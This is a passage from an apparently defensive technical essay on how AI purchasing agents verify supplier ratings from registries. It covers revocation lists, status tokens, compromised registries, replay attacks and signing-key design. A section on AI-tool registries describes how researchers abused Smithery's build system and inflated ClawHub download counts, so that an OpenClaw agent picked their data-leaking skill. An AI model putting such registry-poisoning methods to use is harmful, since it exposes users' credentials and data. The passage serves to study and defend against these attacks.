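bits for each name in it, where p is the chance that a name outside the set matches by accident. Take a registry with a million suppliers, 20,000 of them revoked. A single filter that would probably have no false match among the other 980,000 needs a p of around one in ten million, which takes about 34 bits a name, or 84 kB in total. In a chain, the first layer can have a p of 1 in 50, which takes about 8 bits a name and leaves 19,600 false matches. Each later layer can be cruder still, with a p of one half and only 1.44 bits a name, because the next layer corrects its mistakes. All the layers together come to about 31 kB, and the answers are exact.

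Mozilla tried an early version in Firefox in 2020 but found the downloads too large. The current version uses two layers of a more compact filter and encodes the certificates in separate groups. Firefox downloads a 4 MB snapshot every 45 days and updates it every 12 hours, an average of about 300 kB a day. The snapshot uses roughly one byte for each of the four million revocations, whereas the ordinary lists use about 75 bytes.

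Mozilla turned on CRLite for all desktop users in Firefox 137. As the share of revocation checks that used it rose from zero to 80 per cent, the median time to set up a secure connection fell from 56.4 to 39.9 milliseconds. Live OCSP checks had delayed connections by a median of 100 milliseconds, and Mozilla planned to drop them for the most common type of certificate from Firefox 142. These figures are good evidence that a complete list can be small and fast. The gain in safety is harder to judge because Mozilla does not report how many people the list stopped from visiting sites with revoked certificates.

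A downloaded list can be out of date. If an issuer revokes a certificate just after an update, Firefox may accept it for another 12 hours, plus however long the revocation takes to reach Mozilla's list. A purchasing agent could take 432,000 actions in those 12 hours. An attacker who controls the network can also block updates so that the client keeps its old list. This is harder than blocking a single lookup, because the attacker must start blocking updates before the revocation reaches the client and keep blocking them. The client can also see how old its list is, and could treat a list more than a day old as if it had received no answer.

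Whoever builds the list becomes another central point of failure, because a faulty list reaches every client within hours, much as Cloudflare's oversized file reached its whole network in 2025.

Short certificate lifetimes make revocation lists smaller, because a revoked certificate can come off the list once it has expired. If every certificate lasted for the maximum period, cutting that maximum from 398 days to 47 would shrink the list to about an eighth of its size. The actual reduction will be smaller because many certificates already last 90 days or less. Mozilla supported the cut partly because it would shrink the lists.

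### How agents can check each other offline

The Agent Name Service uses a form of stapling. When an agent registers, the transparency log can issue a receipt, a signed proof that the registration is in the log. In their draft, Courtney and colleagues let the agent attach this receipt to the file in which it describes itself, so a client can check the receipt without contacting the log. Attaching it is optional, but they expect rating services to treat it as the strongest sign of integrity.

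A receipt proves only that something happened in the past. If the registry revokes an agent in June, the receipt for its May registration is still genuine. *ans-verify 0.1.3*, a software library for ANS clients, therefore also accepts a "status token". This signed statement gives the agent's current status, the token's issue and expiry times, and the fingerprints of the agent's valid certificates. The agent sends the token and the receipt with its reply to a web request. The client's software checks the token's signature and expiry time and rejects the agent if its status is "revoked" or "expired". It then compares the agent's certificate with the fingerprints and verifies the receipt.

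If the token is missing or has expired, the library normally falls back to a live lookup. If that fails too, it refuses the agent by default. A company can choose instead to accept a cached answer up to a maximum age.

GoDaddy's *ans* (2026), an open-source version of the registry and the log, gives status tokens a one-hour lifetime. A revoked agent can therefore keep presenting its last token for up to an hour, 12 times the draft's five-minute target for revocations. But an agent that renewed its token 20 minutes before an outage can also keep using it for the first 40 minutes of the outage.

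The client's settings can extend this hour to as much as 25 hours. Computer clocks disagree, so *ans-verify* can be set to accept a token for up to 24 hours after it expires. At 10 actions a second, 25 hours would allow 900,000 actions with a revoked agent. A tolerance of a minute or two would be enough for most clocks.

GoDaddy's software can also verify a receipt on a computer with no network connection, using a saved copy of the log's public key. This confirms that an agent once registered. To check whether the registration is still in force, the computer needs a recent token from that agent, which must have contacted the log within the past hour.

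### Ratings are harder to carry than revocations

Revocation suits these designs because it is a yes-or-no matter and seldom reversed, whereas a rating is a number that can rise and fall throughout the day. ANS status tokens do not contain a rating, and their status is one of five words, such as "active" or "revoked".

A registry could still sign its ratings, as the ANS draft's Trust Index would, and let suppliers attach them. *AGTP-TRUST* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, defines a signed score between 0 and 1 with rules for stating how recent it is. But according to the ANS draft, some of the evidence behind a rating, such as payment disputes, can change within seconds, and an hour-old rating would miss those changes.

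Suppliers could also choose which statement to show. Suppose Northgate's rating moves between 66 and 74, the purchasing agents require 70, and each statement lasts an hour. Northgate can fetch a new statement every minute and present the one with the highest rating that has not expired. If its rating reached 74 at any time in the past hour, the agents see 74 and accept it, even if the rating is now 66. The agents can limit this by requiring a statement issued within the last five minutes, but suppliers then have to renew at least that often, and an outage longer than five minutes leaves them without an acceptable statement.

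Compact filters work poorly for ratings. A registry could publish a filter of all suppliers rated below 70, but a company that requires 80 would need a different one. A supplier whose rating hovers around 70 would also enter and leave the filter repeatedly, and each change would have to go into an update.

A plain table of ratings is simpler. The registry gives each supplier a number and publishes a file with one byte for each rating. For 20,000 suppliers the file is 20 kB. If 1,000 clients each downloaded it every five minutes, the registry would send only about 67 kB a second. With a million suppliers, each client would download 288 MB a day at the same interval. If 1 per cent of ratings changed each hour and each change took four bytes, sending only the changes would reduce this to about 1 MB a day. The registry would have to sign and date every file, and a registry that sells its ratings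 may not want to give every client the whole table.

*Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) defines a standard data format for publishing the status of signed credentials, and the rules for reading it. In November 2026 the standard was awaiting publication by the IETF. It deals with status, so a registry would still need to agree with its clients on how to represent a rating.

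The purchasing company can use different designs for different checks. A supplier's identity rarely changes, so a credential that lasts a few days is reasonable if the agents also download a list of revocations every few minutes. For a price request, an agent can rely on a table of ratings or an attached statement up to an hour old. For a payment of $50,000, the agent should look up the current rating, because the supplier may have chosen which rating to attach.

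## Altered records and stolen registry authority

A data compromise occurs when a registry's record differs from what its operator concluded under its own procedures. The client still gets a prompt, recently dated answer, so its rules for outages and expired copies are not triggered. If dishonest reviewers mislead the operator into rating a bad supplier highly, that is a fault in the procedure and not a data compromise, because the record still matches the operator's conclusion.

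### How false records arise and what a signature proves

An intruder can edit the stored ratings directly, for example by changing a 20 to a 90. An intruder can also steal the password or key that authorises new entries, then submit a false entry in the usual way. Sometimes the registry's own staff or software enters incorrect data, as when a policy record with blank fields reached Google's database in June 2025.

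The client's signature check catches few of these errors:

| What happened | Does the signature check catch it? |
|---|---|
| Someone edited a stored rating, and the registry signs each answer as it sends it | No, because the registry signs the false rating |
| Someone edited a stored rating that the registry had already signed with a key on another machine | Yes, unless the intruder put back an older signed record |
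| Someone stole the account or key that authorises entries | No |
| Staff or software entered the wrong rating | No |

The check confirms only that someone with the registry's private key signed the record. It does not compare the rating with the supplier's deliveries, so a signed record passes whether the rating is 90 or 20.

The best protection against edits is to sign ratings in advance on a machine that an intruder in the database cannot reach. But the client can't tell whether a rating signed a month ago is still current, so the registry also needs to issue a separate, frequent statement of which records are current.

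### One rating goes from 20 to 90

Suppose an intruder changes a bad supplier's rating from 20 to 90 at noon. All 1,000 purchasing agents have the old rating in their caches and refuse the supplier. As these copies expire over the next 300 seconds, each agent fetches the new rating, finds it is above 70 and begins to buy. By 12:05 every agent accepts the supplier. If the agents divide their actions evenly among the 50 suppliers, the company then deals with this one 200 times a second and has made 690,000 false acceptances by one o'clock.

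The caches delay this harm without reducing it. After the registry corrects the rating, agents keep the false 90 for up to another 300 seconds, and those dealings make up for the slow start. If the false rating stays in the registry for T seconds, the company makes on average

200 × T

false acceptances, whatever the cache lifetime. The damage therefore depends on how soon someone notices. It could also be much larger, because agents that always choose the highest-rated supplier might send this one all 10,000 of their actions a second.

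In the reverse case, the intruder lowers Northgate Paper's rating from 82 to 20, and by 12:05 every agent refuses to buy from this honest supplier. The company may hardly notice if others sell the same paper, but Northgate loses this customer and every other customer that relies on the registry. If Northgate is the only source of some part, the company's production stops too.

Northgate will probably complain within hours, because its orders have stopped. The bad supplier with the 90 has no reason to report the mistake, so false acceptances are likely to last longer than false refusals. The best-documented cases, DigiNotar for false acceptances and Orange España for false refusals, fit this.

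### DigiNotar, 2011

DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued certificates for websites, electronic signatures and government computer systems, and browsers worldwide accepted them. After an intruder issued false certificates from its servers, the security firm Fox-IT investigated. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) gives Fox-IT's final findings.

The intruder got into DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June 2011, reached the servers that issued certificates on 1 July and produced the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar kept its private keys in a separate hardware device, which made them very hard to copy, but the intruder could use a key without copying it. Staff had to activate each key with a smartcard. According to their logs, some servers signed revocation lists automatically, so the keys they used must have been active at the time. Anyone who controlled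 such a server could potentially have used its active key to sign a false certificate.

Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates and could not rule out more. The intruder had compromised all eight certificate servers, which also held the logs, and deleted or altered records on them. Suspicious log entries could still suggest what the intruder had done, but their absence did not prove that nothing else had happened.

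An attacker used one of the false certificates, which covered every subdomain of google.com, to intercept the traffic of Google users. Investigators estimated how many people the attack reached from the requests that users' browsers sent to DigiNotar's revocation service to check the certificate. The requests came from 298,140 internet addresses, about 95 per cent of them in Iran. The number of people is uncertain because several can share an address and some older browsers never made the check.

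DigiNotar had an automated test that compared the certificates on its servers with its office records. The test had stopped working, and when staff restored it on 19 July it revealed a mismatch. They revoked the false certificates they found and believed by the end of the month that they had contained the break-in, but they had missed the one for Google. Heavy use of it began on 4 August, and on 28 August a customer of an Iranian internet provider reported on a Google forum that the Chrome browser had blocked Gmail. Chrome ran an extra check, known as pinning, on certificates for Google's own sites, so it rejected this one despite DigiNotar's valid signature. DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day.

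The revocation service's logs could have exposed the attack weeks earlier. Clients were requesting the status of serial numbers that DigiNotar had no record of issuing, and at first the service treated those certificates as valid. Hoogstraaten and colleagues recommend watching for such requests. A trust registry could watch for forged records with unknown numbers in the same way, but this would not reveal a false rating in a record it had issued.

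Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) explains why Firefox stopped trusting all of DigiNotar's certificates instead of blocking only the false ones. Nobody could tell how many false certificates there were, and people had already encountered them in real use. DigiNotar had known about some of them for six weeks without warning Mozilla. At the Dutch government's request, Mozilla first exempted certificates that DigiNotar issued under a government programme. Mozilla withdrew the exemption when, after an audit, the government no longer considered those certificates safe.

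Removing DigiNotar did the most harm to automated systems. According to the trade magazine CIO, the company had issued 57,956 certificates in the Netherlands, and the interior minister warned that withdrawing them immediately could block communication between computers. The Dutch vehicle registry had to change certificates at the same time as the police, insurers and every other organisation connected to it. The government chose to replace the certificates gradually. At its explicit request, Microsoft delayed the update that blocked DigiNotar's certificates by a week in the Netherlands (Forstrom, 2011, *More on Microsoft's response to the DigiNotar compromise*). The delay kept Dutch services running but left computers there without the new protection unless their owners installed the update themselves.

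IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* cites a newspaper report that the government advised citizens to deal with it on paper for the time being. Ministers reported no major uncontrollable problems, and the railways and Schiphol airport carried on as normal. DigiNotar went bankrupt on 20 September. If the purchasing company had to stop trusting its registry, its agents would lose the ratings of all 50 suppliers at once, and would have no paper procedure unless someone had prepared one.

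### Orange España, 3 January 2024

The intruder at Orange España, Spain's second-largest mobile operator, did not break into a registry's servers. RIPE NCC, the registry for internet addresses in Europe and some neighbouring regions, lets address holders publish their RPKI routing records through an online account. Each record names the network that may announce a block of addresses, and can limit how small a part of the block that network may announce separately. A route is valid if at least one record matches it. If records cover the addresses but none matches, the route is invalid and many networks discard it. Networks generally accept a route that no record covers.

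Someone logged in to Orange's account with the password "ripeadmin", which had turned up in a public leak. Cartwright-Cox (2024) notes in *Signed but not secure* that the account had no second login step.

APNIC's *Digging into the Orange España Hack* (2024) reconstructs the changes from archived records. In the morning, the intruder published a record that correctly named Orange as the holder of a large block of addresses but did not allow it to announce smaller parts of the block. Many of Orange's routes were for such parts, so they became invalid. Minutes later, someone added records for all the smaller parts except one. Over four hours, the route for that part dropped to as few as a fifth of the sources from which Kentik, a network-monitoring company, collects routing data.

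At about 14:20 UTC the intruder published records that assigned Orange's addresses to another network. Two of them covered about a million addresses each and made more than a thousand routes invalid. The number of Orange's routes in circulation fell from around 9,200 to 7,400, and traffic to its customers dropped sharply until just before 18:00. The signatures on the records were genuine, so careful checking led networks to discard Orange's routes, which they would have had no reason to do if they had ignored the records.

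Orange had apparently never published a routing record from this account before, although other parts of the company had published some for it. Staying out of the registry did not protect Orange, because the intruder could create records that made its routes invalid. An honest supplier without a rating runs the same risk if someone who steals its registry account can enter a bad rating.

Routes that were invalid for just a few minutes that morning lost only part of their reach, because the new records had not yet spread everywhere. Slow updates can therefore give an operator time to withdraw a false record. If the registry in the purchasing example corrects a false rating after 30 seconds, only about a tenth of the agents will have fetched the false one.

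According to Pacific Wave's *Three Quick Guidelines to Help Your Organization Stay Safe from RPKI-Related Hacking*, the intruder had also changed the account's password, so Orange could not quickly undo the damage. When its engineers regained the account, they published correct records for the large blocks but again did not allow for the smaller parts, so over a thousand routes stayed invalid until 8 January. Customers remained reachable because other networks could use the valid routes for the whole blocks.

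### Smithery and ClawHub

Registries for AI tools have had similar weaknesses. Smithery lists MCP servers and hosts many of them. In June 2025, researchers at the security company GitGuardian found that Smithery did not properly check the settings file that developers submit with their code. The file names a folder to build from, and the researchers entered "..", which means the folder one level up. Smithery's build system then gave their code access to files outside their project, including one that held a key to Smithery's account with a hosting company.

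Smithery's build software needed that key only to store packaged programs, but the key also let the researchers run commands on more than 3,000 hosted applications, most of them MCP servers. They recorded the incoming traffic on one server and found a client's secret key for another online service. They reported the flaw on 13 June. Smithery replaced its own key on 14 June and finished the repair on 15 June. GitGuardian reports no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

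An attacker with this key could have made a server's software copy clients' keys or send harmful instructions to their AI models without changing the name or description in the server's listing. A signature on the listing would have stayed valid because it covers the description, not what the server does.

The flaw in ClawHub more closely resembles the edited rating. ClawHub is a public registry of skills for OpenClaw, an AI agent. A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that the agent can follow. Its download count affects its rank in search results. Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* describes how anyone could inflate that count until March 2026. The normal download route limited requests and counted each user at most once an hour for each skill. But the developers had left a second function publicly accessible, and it raised the count without these checks.

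Silverfort's researchers published an email management skill on ClawHub and made more than 20,000 false download requests for it. Within minutes the skill led the results in its category. Over six days it ran about 3,900 times in more than 50 cities, each time sending the researchers the user's name and network domain. When the researchers asked their own OpenClaw agent to choose a skill for email and calendar tasks, the agent chose theirs and gave the skill's top score as the reason. ClawHub's developers fixed the flaw within 24 hours of the researchers reporting it.

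Silverfort mentions no criminal use of the flaw, but strangers, some at public companies, ran code promoted by a false count. The researchers did not publish a similar skill with an accurate count for comparison, so it is uncertain how many of the 3,900 runs the false count caused. O'Reilly, another researcher, had earlier told The Stack about pushing a skill's count above 4,000 through a flaw in the same registry.

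ClawHub has since added automatic scanning for malicious skills, but Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five that the scans had not blocked between February and May 2026. Nobody had to alter ClawHub's records to get these skills through, but a client that installs one is affected in the same way as if the records had been altered.

### Limiting what one stolen key can do

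Orange's account could change records only for Orange's own addresses, whereas DigiNotar's servers could issue a certificate for any website. Narrow permissions limit how many parties a theft affects, though they do not prevent it. A second login step would probably have stopped an intruder who had only a leaked password. It would have done less at DigiNotar, where the intruder controlled the servers that issued the certificates.

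The Update Framework, which Samuel and colleagues described in 2010 for software downloads, starts from the assumption that attackers will eventually steal some keys. It divides the work of signing among several keys and keeps the most powerful ones offline. A trust registry could adapt it like this:

| Key | What it signs | What a thief could do with this key alone |
|---|---|---|
| Rating key | Each supplier's rating | Sign false ratings, which clients reject because the current list does not include them |
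| List key | A list of the current version of every rating | Sign a false list, which clients reject because no recent time statement refers to it |
| Time key | A statement, every few minutes, of which list is the latest | Make clients keep using an old list as if it were new |
| Root key | The list of keys that may do each job | Replace all the other keys |

An intruder now needs the first three keys to make clients accept a new false rating. A rating can keep an old signature because the time statement shows that it is still current. But the registry must produce that statement every few minutes, so the time key has to stay on a connected machine. If that machine fails, clients stop accepting ratings after a few minutes.

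The registry can also require several signatures for the same job. Suppose three people each hold a root key, any two can approve a change, and each key has a 1 per cent chance of theft in a year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least two is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or 0.03 per cent. The arrangement also helps when a holder is away. If each is unreachable 5 per cent of the time, at least two are reachable more than 99 per cent of the time. Requiring all three signatures would make theft rarer still, but the registry would then be unable to make a change about 14 per cent of the time.

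These figures hold only if an intruder has to steal each key separately. Fox-IT's interim report on DigiNotar, quoted in IEEE Spectrum, found that a single username and password gave access to all the certificate servers. Three keys on three of those servers would have given little more protection than a single key.

People also can't approve every rating change, since 200 of the 20,000 entries in the invented catalogue change each hour. The registry could sign small changes automatically and require a person's signature when a rating rises by more than 20 points in a month. The limit has to apply to the total rise over the month, because otherwise an intruder could raise a rating from 20 to 90 in small steps. A person may still approve a false rating if they check it against a corrupted database.

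The purchasing company can make a similar check, much as Chrome checked certificates for Google's sites. Its software could hold all orders to a supplier whose rating has jumped until an employee investigates. The first agent to fetch the new rating would then catch the rise from 20 to 90. This delays business with an honest supplier that has just cleared its name, and it can't help with a new supplier that has no earlier rating.

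Another approach makes any edit to a record detectable. *The AGNTCY Agent Directory Service* (Muscariello, Pandey and Polic, 2025) describes a directory of AI agents in which each record's address is its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its content. If anyone changes the record, the fingerprint no longer matches the address, and the client rejects the record. A new evaluation therefore needs a new record with a new address, which the client finds through an index.

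An attacker who controls the index can lead clients to a different record that is intact. Deleting part of the index can also mislead them. If a client searches for healthcare agents that can summarise text and the healthcare index is missing, the design drops the healthcare condition and returns text-summarising agents from every field. Muscariello and colleagues aim for a system in which no single compromised component can produce an undetectable forgery, but they make publishers' signatures optional, and a hash without a signature does not show who wrote the record.

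### Public logs and conflicting answers

DigiNotar's intruder could issue certificates in secret and then tamper with the only logs of them. A transparency log prevents this if clients refuse any record missing from the log, because the intruder must then publish a false record to use it.

The log's software computes a hash for every entry, then combines the hashes in pairs, round after round, until one remains. The operator signs this root hash and the number of entries. To prove that a rating is in a log of about a million entries, the log supplies only 20 other hashes, one for each round of pairing, since 2²⁰ is about a million. The client combines them with the hash of the rating and checks that the result equals the signed root. A similar proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's, so nobody can remove or rewrite an entry without being detected.

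If browsers had required such proof in 2011, Google could have found the false certificate in a public log on 10 July, 49 days before the warning on its forum. But the certificate would still have worked until somebody noticed the entry and acted. In the purchasing example, all the agents accept the false 90 within five minutes. If someone checks the log once an hour and the registry corrects the error immediately, the company still makes 360,000 false acceptances on average.

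Logs are likely to work less well for ratings than for certificates. Google has a strong reason to look for certificates in its name that it did not request, and can easily recognise one. A supplier that finds it has an undeserved 90 will not report it. Anyone else would need the evidence behind the rating to know that it was false. Rivals and former customers might have some of that evidence, but the registry's staff are best placed to compare the log with their case files, as DigiNotar's test did with its office records. That comparison has to run on a separate system, and someone has to notice if it stops.

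The registry could publish each increase in a rating an hour before clients may use it, which would leave time to catch false increases, and apply reductions at once. Honest suppliers would wait an hour longer for a better rating. The rule would not delay an intruder who lowers the ratings of honest suppliers, but delaying reductions as well would keep bad suppliers trusted for longer.

A dishonest operator, or a thief with its keys, can also try to hide a false entry by keeping two versions of the log and showing the false one only to chosen clients. Giving different clients different answers to the same question is called equivocation. Each client's proof succeeds because the rating it received is in the version of the log it sees.

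Clients can detect this by comparing signed root hashes. If two roots cover the same number of entries but differ, the pair proves to anyone that the registry's key signed two conflicting logs. If one log is longer, the client can ask for proof that the longer log contains the shorter one. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 purchasing agents receive the false version and each agent compares its root with that of one other agent chosen at random. Each of the ten has a 99 per cent chance of picking an agent with the true version, so discovery is almost certain.

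But if the agents get their records through the company's shared cache, an attacker can send the false version to the cache, and all 1,000 will agree. The company therefore has to compare roots with outsiders. Suppliers could include the latest root they have seen in their messages, or independent organisations could sign each root after checking that it extends the previous one. The company also needs a rule for what agents should do when a proof is missing. Clients of the Agent Name Service fall back to a weaker check when they can't reach the log, so an attacker who can block the log can avoid the comparison.

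Without a log, the company can request the same rating from two places and compare the answers. If they differ, one copy may just be out of date, so each record needs a version number. Different version numbers usually point to a stale copy, but different ratings under the same version number are a sign of equivocation.

### Which ratings to discard

Recovery is easiest when only a few records have been edited and the signing keys are safe. The registry publishes corrected ratings with higher version numbers, and the purchasing agents replace the false ones within 300 seconds. Clients that rely on downloaded tables or attached statements may keep a false rating for an hour or more unless they receive a list of the record numbers to discard.

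If the registry's operators know when the intruder arrived but not which records changed, they can restore a copy from before that date. Doing so also erases every legitimate change made since then. Nine days passed between DigiNotar's first false certificate and its discovery. Going back that far in the invented catalogue would undo 43,200 changes, including genuine findings against bad suppliers. Staff would have to enter those again from their case files, starting with the reductions.

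DigiNotar could not list the certificates its intruder had issued. Its revocation service had treated unknown serial numbers as valid, but on 1 September, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar changed it to accept only certificates on a list of known good ones. A trust registry could likewise tell clients to refuse every supplier except those whose ratings its staff have rechecked. But Fox-IT could not rule out false certificates with the same serial numbers and dates as genuine ones, which a list of serial numbers would let through. This was one reason why all the certificates from the affected servers had to be withdrawn.

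Dates are also unreliable after a signing key is stolen, because the thief can sign a false rating today and date it last month. Firefox at first let users override its warning for DigiNotar certificates from before July 2011 but not for later ones. Daniel Veditz, a Mozilla developer, conceded in a comment on Mozilla's announcement that the intruder could have forged the dates if he had a certificate that could sign others, though the evidence suggested that he did not. A position in a transparency log is harder to fake, because other people already hold the earlier roots. The registry can therefore tell clients to discard every rating after a particular entry number.

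Clients need a way to verify that this instruction is genuine. If the registry signs it with the stolen key, they can't tell it from a message sent by the thief. The thief could then stop the whole company's buying by telling its agents to discard everything. The Update Framework uses root keys for this. The agents have the public root keys from the start, and they accept a replacement signing key and the last entry to trust only if enough root key holders have signed the message. Without such keys, someone has to update every client by hand, as browser makers did for DigiNotar.

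The agents should not all discard their ratings in the same second, since that would cause the same surge of 50,000 lookups as a restart. They can check suppliers with pending payments first and delay other orders for a few minutes.

New ratings do not undo purchases that the agents have already made. If each agent stores with every order the record number of the rating it relied on, the company can find the orders that relied on the false record, cancel the unpaid ones and ask its bank to stop payments still on their way. Otherwise it has to review every order since the break-in, and it may not know when that was.

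## Interception between the registry and the client

In a man-in-the-middle attack, the registry's record is correct and current, but someone between the registry and the client controls what the client receives. The attacker may run a fake wireless network, work for an internet provider, or have broken into a gateway or hosting company that carries the traffic. A client on another connection would still get the right answer, whereas an altered record in the registry's database would mislead both clients.

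### Reading, blocking, replaying and forging

An attacker in this position can do four things, and each needs its own defence.

| Act | Effect on a purchasing agent | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Read the lookup | No error by itself, but a fraudster learns which suppliers to imitate | Encryption, or fewer lookups |
| Block the answer | Either error, depending on the agent's rule for silence | Copies from elsewhere, and a suitable rule for silence |
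| Replay an old answer | Trust in a supplier whose rating has fallen, or refusal of one whose rating has risen | Dates, version numbers and one-time request numbers |
| Forge a new answer | Either error, for any supplier | The registry's signature |

An attacker who controls the only connection to the registry can always block its messages, because cryptographic checks cannot guarantee delivery. An agent that rejects a replayed or forged answer is also left without a valid one. If it then goes ahead anyway, as it might during an ordinary outage, the attacker gets the same result as from a successful forgery.

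The agent should therefore be stricter after a failed signature check than after getting no reply. Networks often lose messages by accident, but they rarely deliver a complete record with a wrong signature. The company could let its agents ask for prices when the registry doesn't reply, but have them stop dealing with a supplier and alert an employee when a signature check fails. A registry that changes its signing key without warning would trigger the same alert for every supplier.

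### Protecting the connection and signing the record

Transport Layer Security (TLS), the standard behind https web addresses, protects a connection between two machines. The agent checks that the machine at the other end has a certificate for the registry's name. The two machines then agree on secret keys, and after that nobody between them can read the messages or change them unnoticed. This protection ends at the machine that holds the certificate's key. If the agent gets its ratings from a mirror, the registry has one protected connection to the mirror and the agent has another. The mirror could change a rating from 82 to 92 before passing it on.

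A signature on a record lets the client detect changes made anywhere between the registry and the client, even if the record passes through several mirrors and caches. But the signature stays valid after the rating changes, so it can't show that a record is out of date. It also doesn't hide the record, so the purchasing agents need TLS as well as signatures to keep their lookups private.

In 2025 attackers exploited the updater for Notepad++, a free text editor, because it lacked the second kind of protection. The updater asks a web server where to find the newest version, then downloads and runs it. CERT-Renater's *Notepad++ Hijacked by State-Sponsored Hackers* (2026) reproduces the developer's account. From June 2025, attackers who had broken into the hosting company's systems sent selected users to servers that offered malicious updates. The hosting company believes the attackers lost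 access to the server during maintenance on 2 September. They still had passwords for the company's internal services and could keep redirecting traffic until 2 December. Outside experts think the attack stopped on 10 November. WASOC's *NotepadPlusPlus Hijacked by State-Sponsored Hackers* (2026), a Western Australian government advisory, cites a report that attributes the attack to Lotus Blossom, a Chinese hacking group.

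TLS alone could not have prevented this, because the protected connection ended inside the hosting company's systems. The developer might not have noticed the attack even by testing the updater every day, because the attackers redirected only selected users.

Notepad++ (2025) acknowledged a weakness in how the updater checked its downloads. Since December 2025 the updater has verified the signature and certificate of each downloaded program and stopped if either is wrong. *Notepad++ v8.9.2 Release* (donho, February 2026) announced an additional check of the signature on the server's response. That same month the US government added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-15556* (2026). In the discussion below the announcement, a user complained that many people were leaving out the updater even when they installed a repaired version. Leaving it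 out protected them against false updates, but it also meant they no longer received security fixes automatically.

Checking the program's signature stops the updater from running software the attackers wrote. But an older version of Notepad++ also has a valid signature, so an attacker could offer that instead, with any flaws the developer has since fixed.

### An old rating with a valid signature

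A trust registry's clients have the same problem with old ratings. Suppose the registry rated a supplier 90 last month and has since lowered the rating to 20. An attacker on the path saved last month's record and now sends it to any purchasing agent that looks up the supplier. The record has a genuine signature, the right name and key, and a rating above the required 70, so an agent that doesn't check the date accepts it.

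The 300-second lifetime gives no protection if the agent counts it from the moment the record arrives. Every five minutes the agent discards its copy, asks again and receives the same 90. It deals with each supplier once every five seconds, so it makes 17,280 false acceptances a day until the attacker stops.

If the signed part of the record includes the time of issue, the agent can reject any record more than 300 seconds old, including last month's. The attacker can then at most save the last good record issued before the rating falls and use it until it is 300 seconds old. After that, the agent has no acceptable answer and follows its rule for when the registry doesn't respond.

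The agent's clock matters too, because the attacker may be able to turn it back if the agent sets it from an unprotected source on the same network. Software makers also allow for slightly wrong clocks, sometimes generously. According to Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox* (2021), Firefox treated a certificate status reply without an expiry time as valid for 24 hours, plus another 24 hours in case the computer's clock was wrong.

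Security engineers distinguish two attacks that use old records. In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps delivering the version the client already has, so the client never learns of a newer one. In a rollback attack, the attacker gets a client that has already received the newer version to go back to an older one.

Suppose a registry issues version 41 of a supplier's record at noon, with a rating of 90, and version 42 at 12:10, with a rating of 20. Each version is valid for an hour. At 12:20 neither has expired, so an attacker could replace 42 with 41 if an agent checked only the dates. An agent that has received 42 and remembers the highest version it has seen will reject 41. But an agent that has received only 41 will accept it, and an attacker who blocks 42 can keep that agent using the old rating until 41 expires at 1:00.

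A one-time request number, or nonce, stops both attacks. The agent sends a new long random number with each lookup, and the registry includes it in the signed part of its answer. An answer saved from an earlier lookup contains a different number, so the agent can reject it.

| What the agent checks | Freeze attack | Rollback attack | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry time | Ends when the record expires | Ends when the old record expires | A correct clock, and regular new signatures |
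| Version number | Not stopped | Stopped if the agent has already seen the newer version | A memory that survives restarts |
| One-time request number | Stopped | Stopped | A new signature for every lookup |

Request numbers would add considerably to the registry's work, because it could not sign anything in advance. A registry that signs all 20,000 records in the invented catalogue every 300 seconds makes about 67 signatures a second, however many clients it has. If it used request numbers, a thousand companies like the one in the example would need 167,000 signatures a second. Mirrors could no longer answer on the registry's behalf, and the signing key would have to stay on a connected machine. The company could use request numbers only for large payments and rely on dates and version numbers for the rest.

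The agents should also use a shared store to keep the highest version numbers they have seen. Otherwise, an agent that restarts with an empty memory will accept an old record such as version 41. If each supplier's record has its own version number, an attacker can withhold one supplier's update and pass on the rest. The Update Framework therefore adds a signed list of all current versions.

The web's certificate system saves computation by allowing signed status replies to be reused. Under the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, a signed OCSP reply about a website's certificate must stay valid for at least eight hours and at most ten days, and issuers may ignore the one-time number (nonce) that a client sends to detect old replies. Someone who saves a good reply just before the issuer revokes a certificate can therefore replay it for up to ten days to make the certificate look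 valid. A purchasing agent that takes ten actions a second would take 8.64 million in that time.

### How an encrypted connection can reach the wrong machine

To connect to the registry, an agent looks up the registry's network address in DNS, sends messages across the network to that address, and checks the certificate of the machine that replies. An attacker can make the wrong machine reply by changing the registry's DNS record or diverting the messages on their way. Without a certificate in the registry's name, that machine should fail the agent's check.

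The attack succeeds if the client skips that check, which can happen when a programmer turns it off for testing and forgets to turn it back on. It also succeeds if the attacker has a certificate that an issuer should not have issued. An intruder produced such certificates by breaking into the issuer DigiNotar. An attacker can also deceive an honest issuer, because issuers check who controls a domain using the same DNS and routes that the attacker has diverted.

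On 24 April 2018, attackers diverted traffic meant for Amazon's DNS service, which answers address lookups for many companies' domains. When several announced routes cover an address, networks use the one for the smallest block of addresses. Routing data in Internet Society (2018) shows that Amazon was announcing its addresses in blocks of 512, and that just after 11:05 UTC another network began announcing Amazon addresses in blocks of 256. Networks that accepted the new announcements sent Amazon's DNS traffic to the attackers.

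The false DNS servers gave out a wrong address for MyEtherWallet, a website where people manage cryptocurrency, and sent its visitors to a server in Russia. Virus Bulletin's *$150k in cryptocurrency stolen through combined BGP-DNS hijack* (2018) puts the loss at $150,000. The false servers answered only for that website, so lookups for other domains failed. The diversion lasted about two hours and affected only some places. According to *BGP leaks and crypto currencies* (Cloudflare, 2018), Cloudflare's public DNS service gave out the false address in 11 cities, including Chicago and Sydney, and worked normally elsewhere.

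The impostor website had no certificate from a recognised issuer, so browsers showed a warning that victims had to click past. An agent that always checks certificates would have refused to connect.

By 2022 attackers had overcome this obstacle. APNIC's *What can be learned from BGP hijacks targeting cryptocurrency services?* (2022) compares the Amazon case with an attack on Celer Bridge, a service for moving cryptocurrency, whose users lost money over about two hours. The attackers first used the diverted route to obtain a valid certificate, so a browser or agent that checked the certificate correctly would have found nothing wrong.

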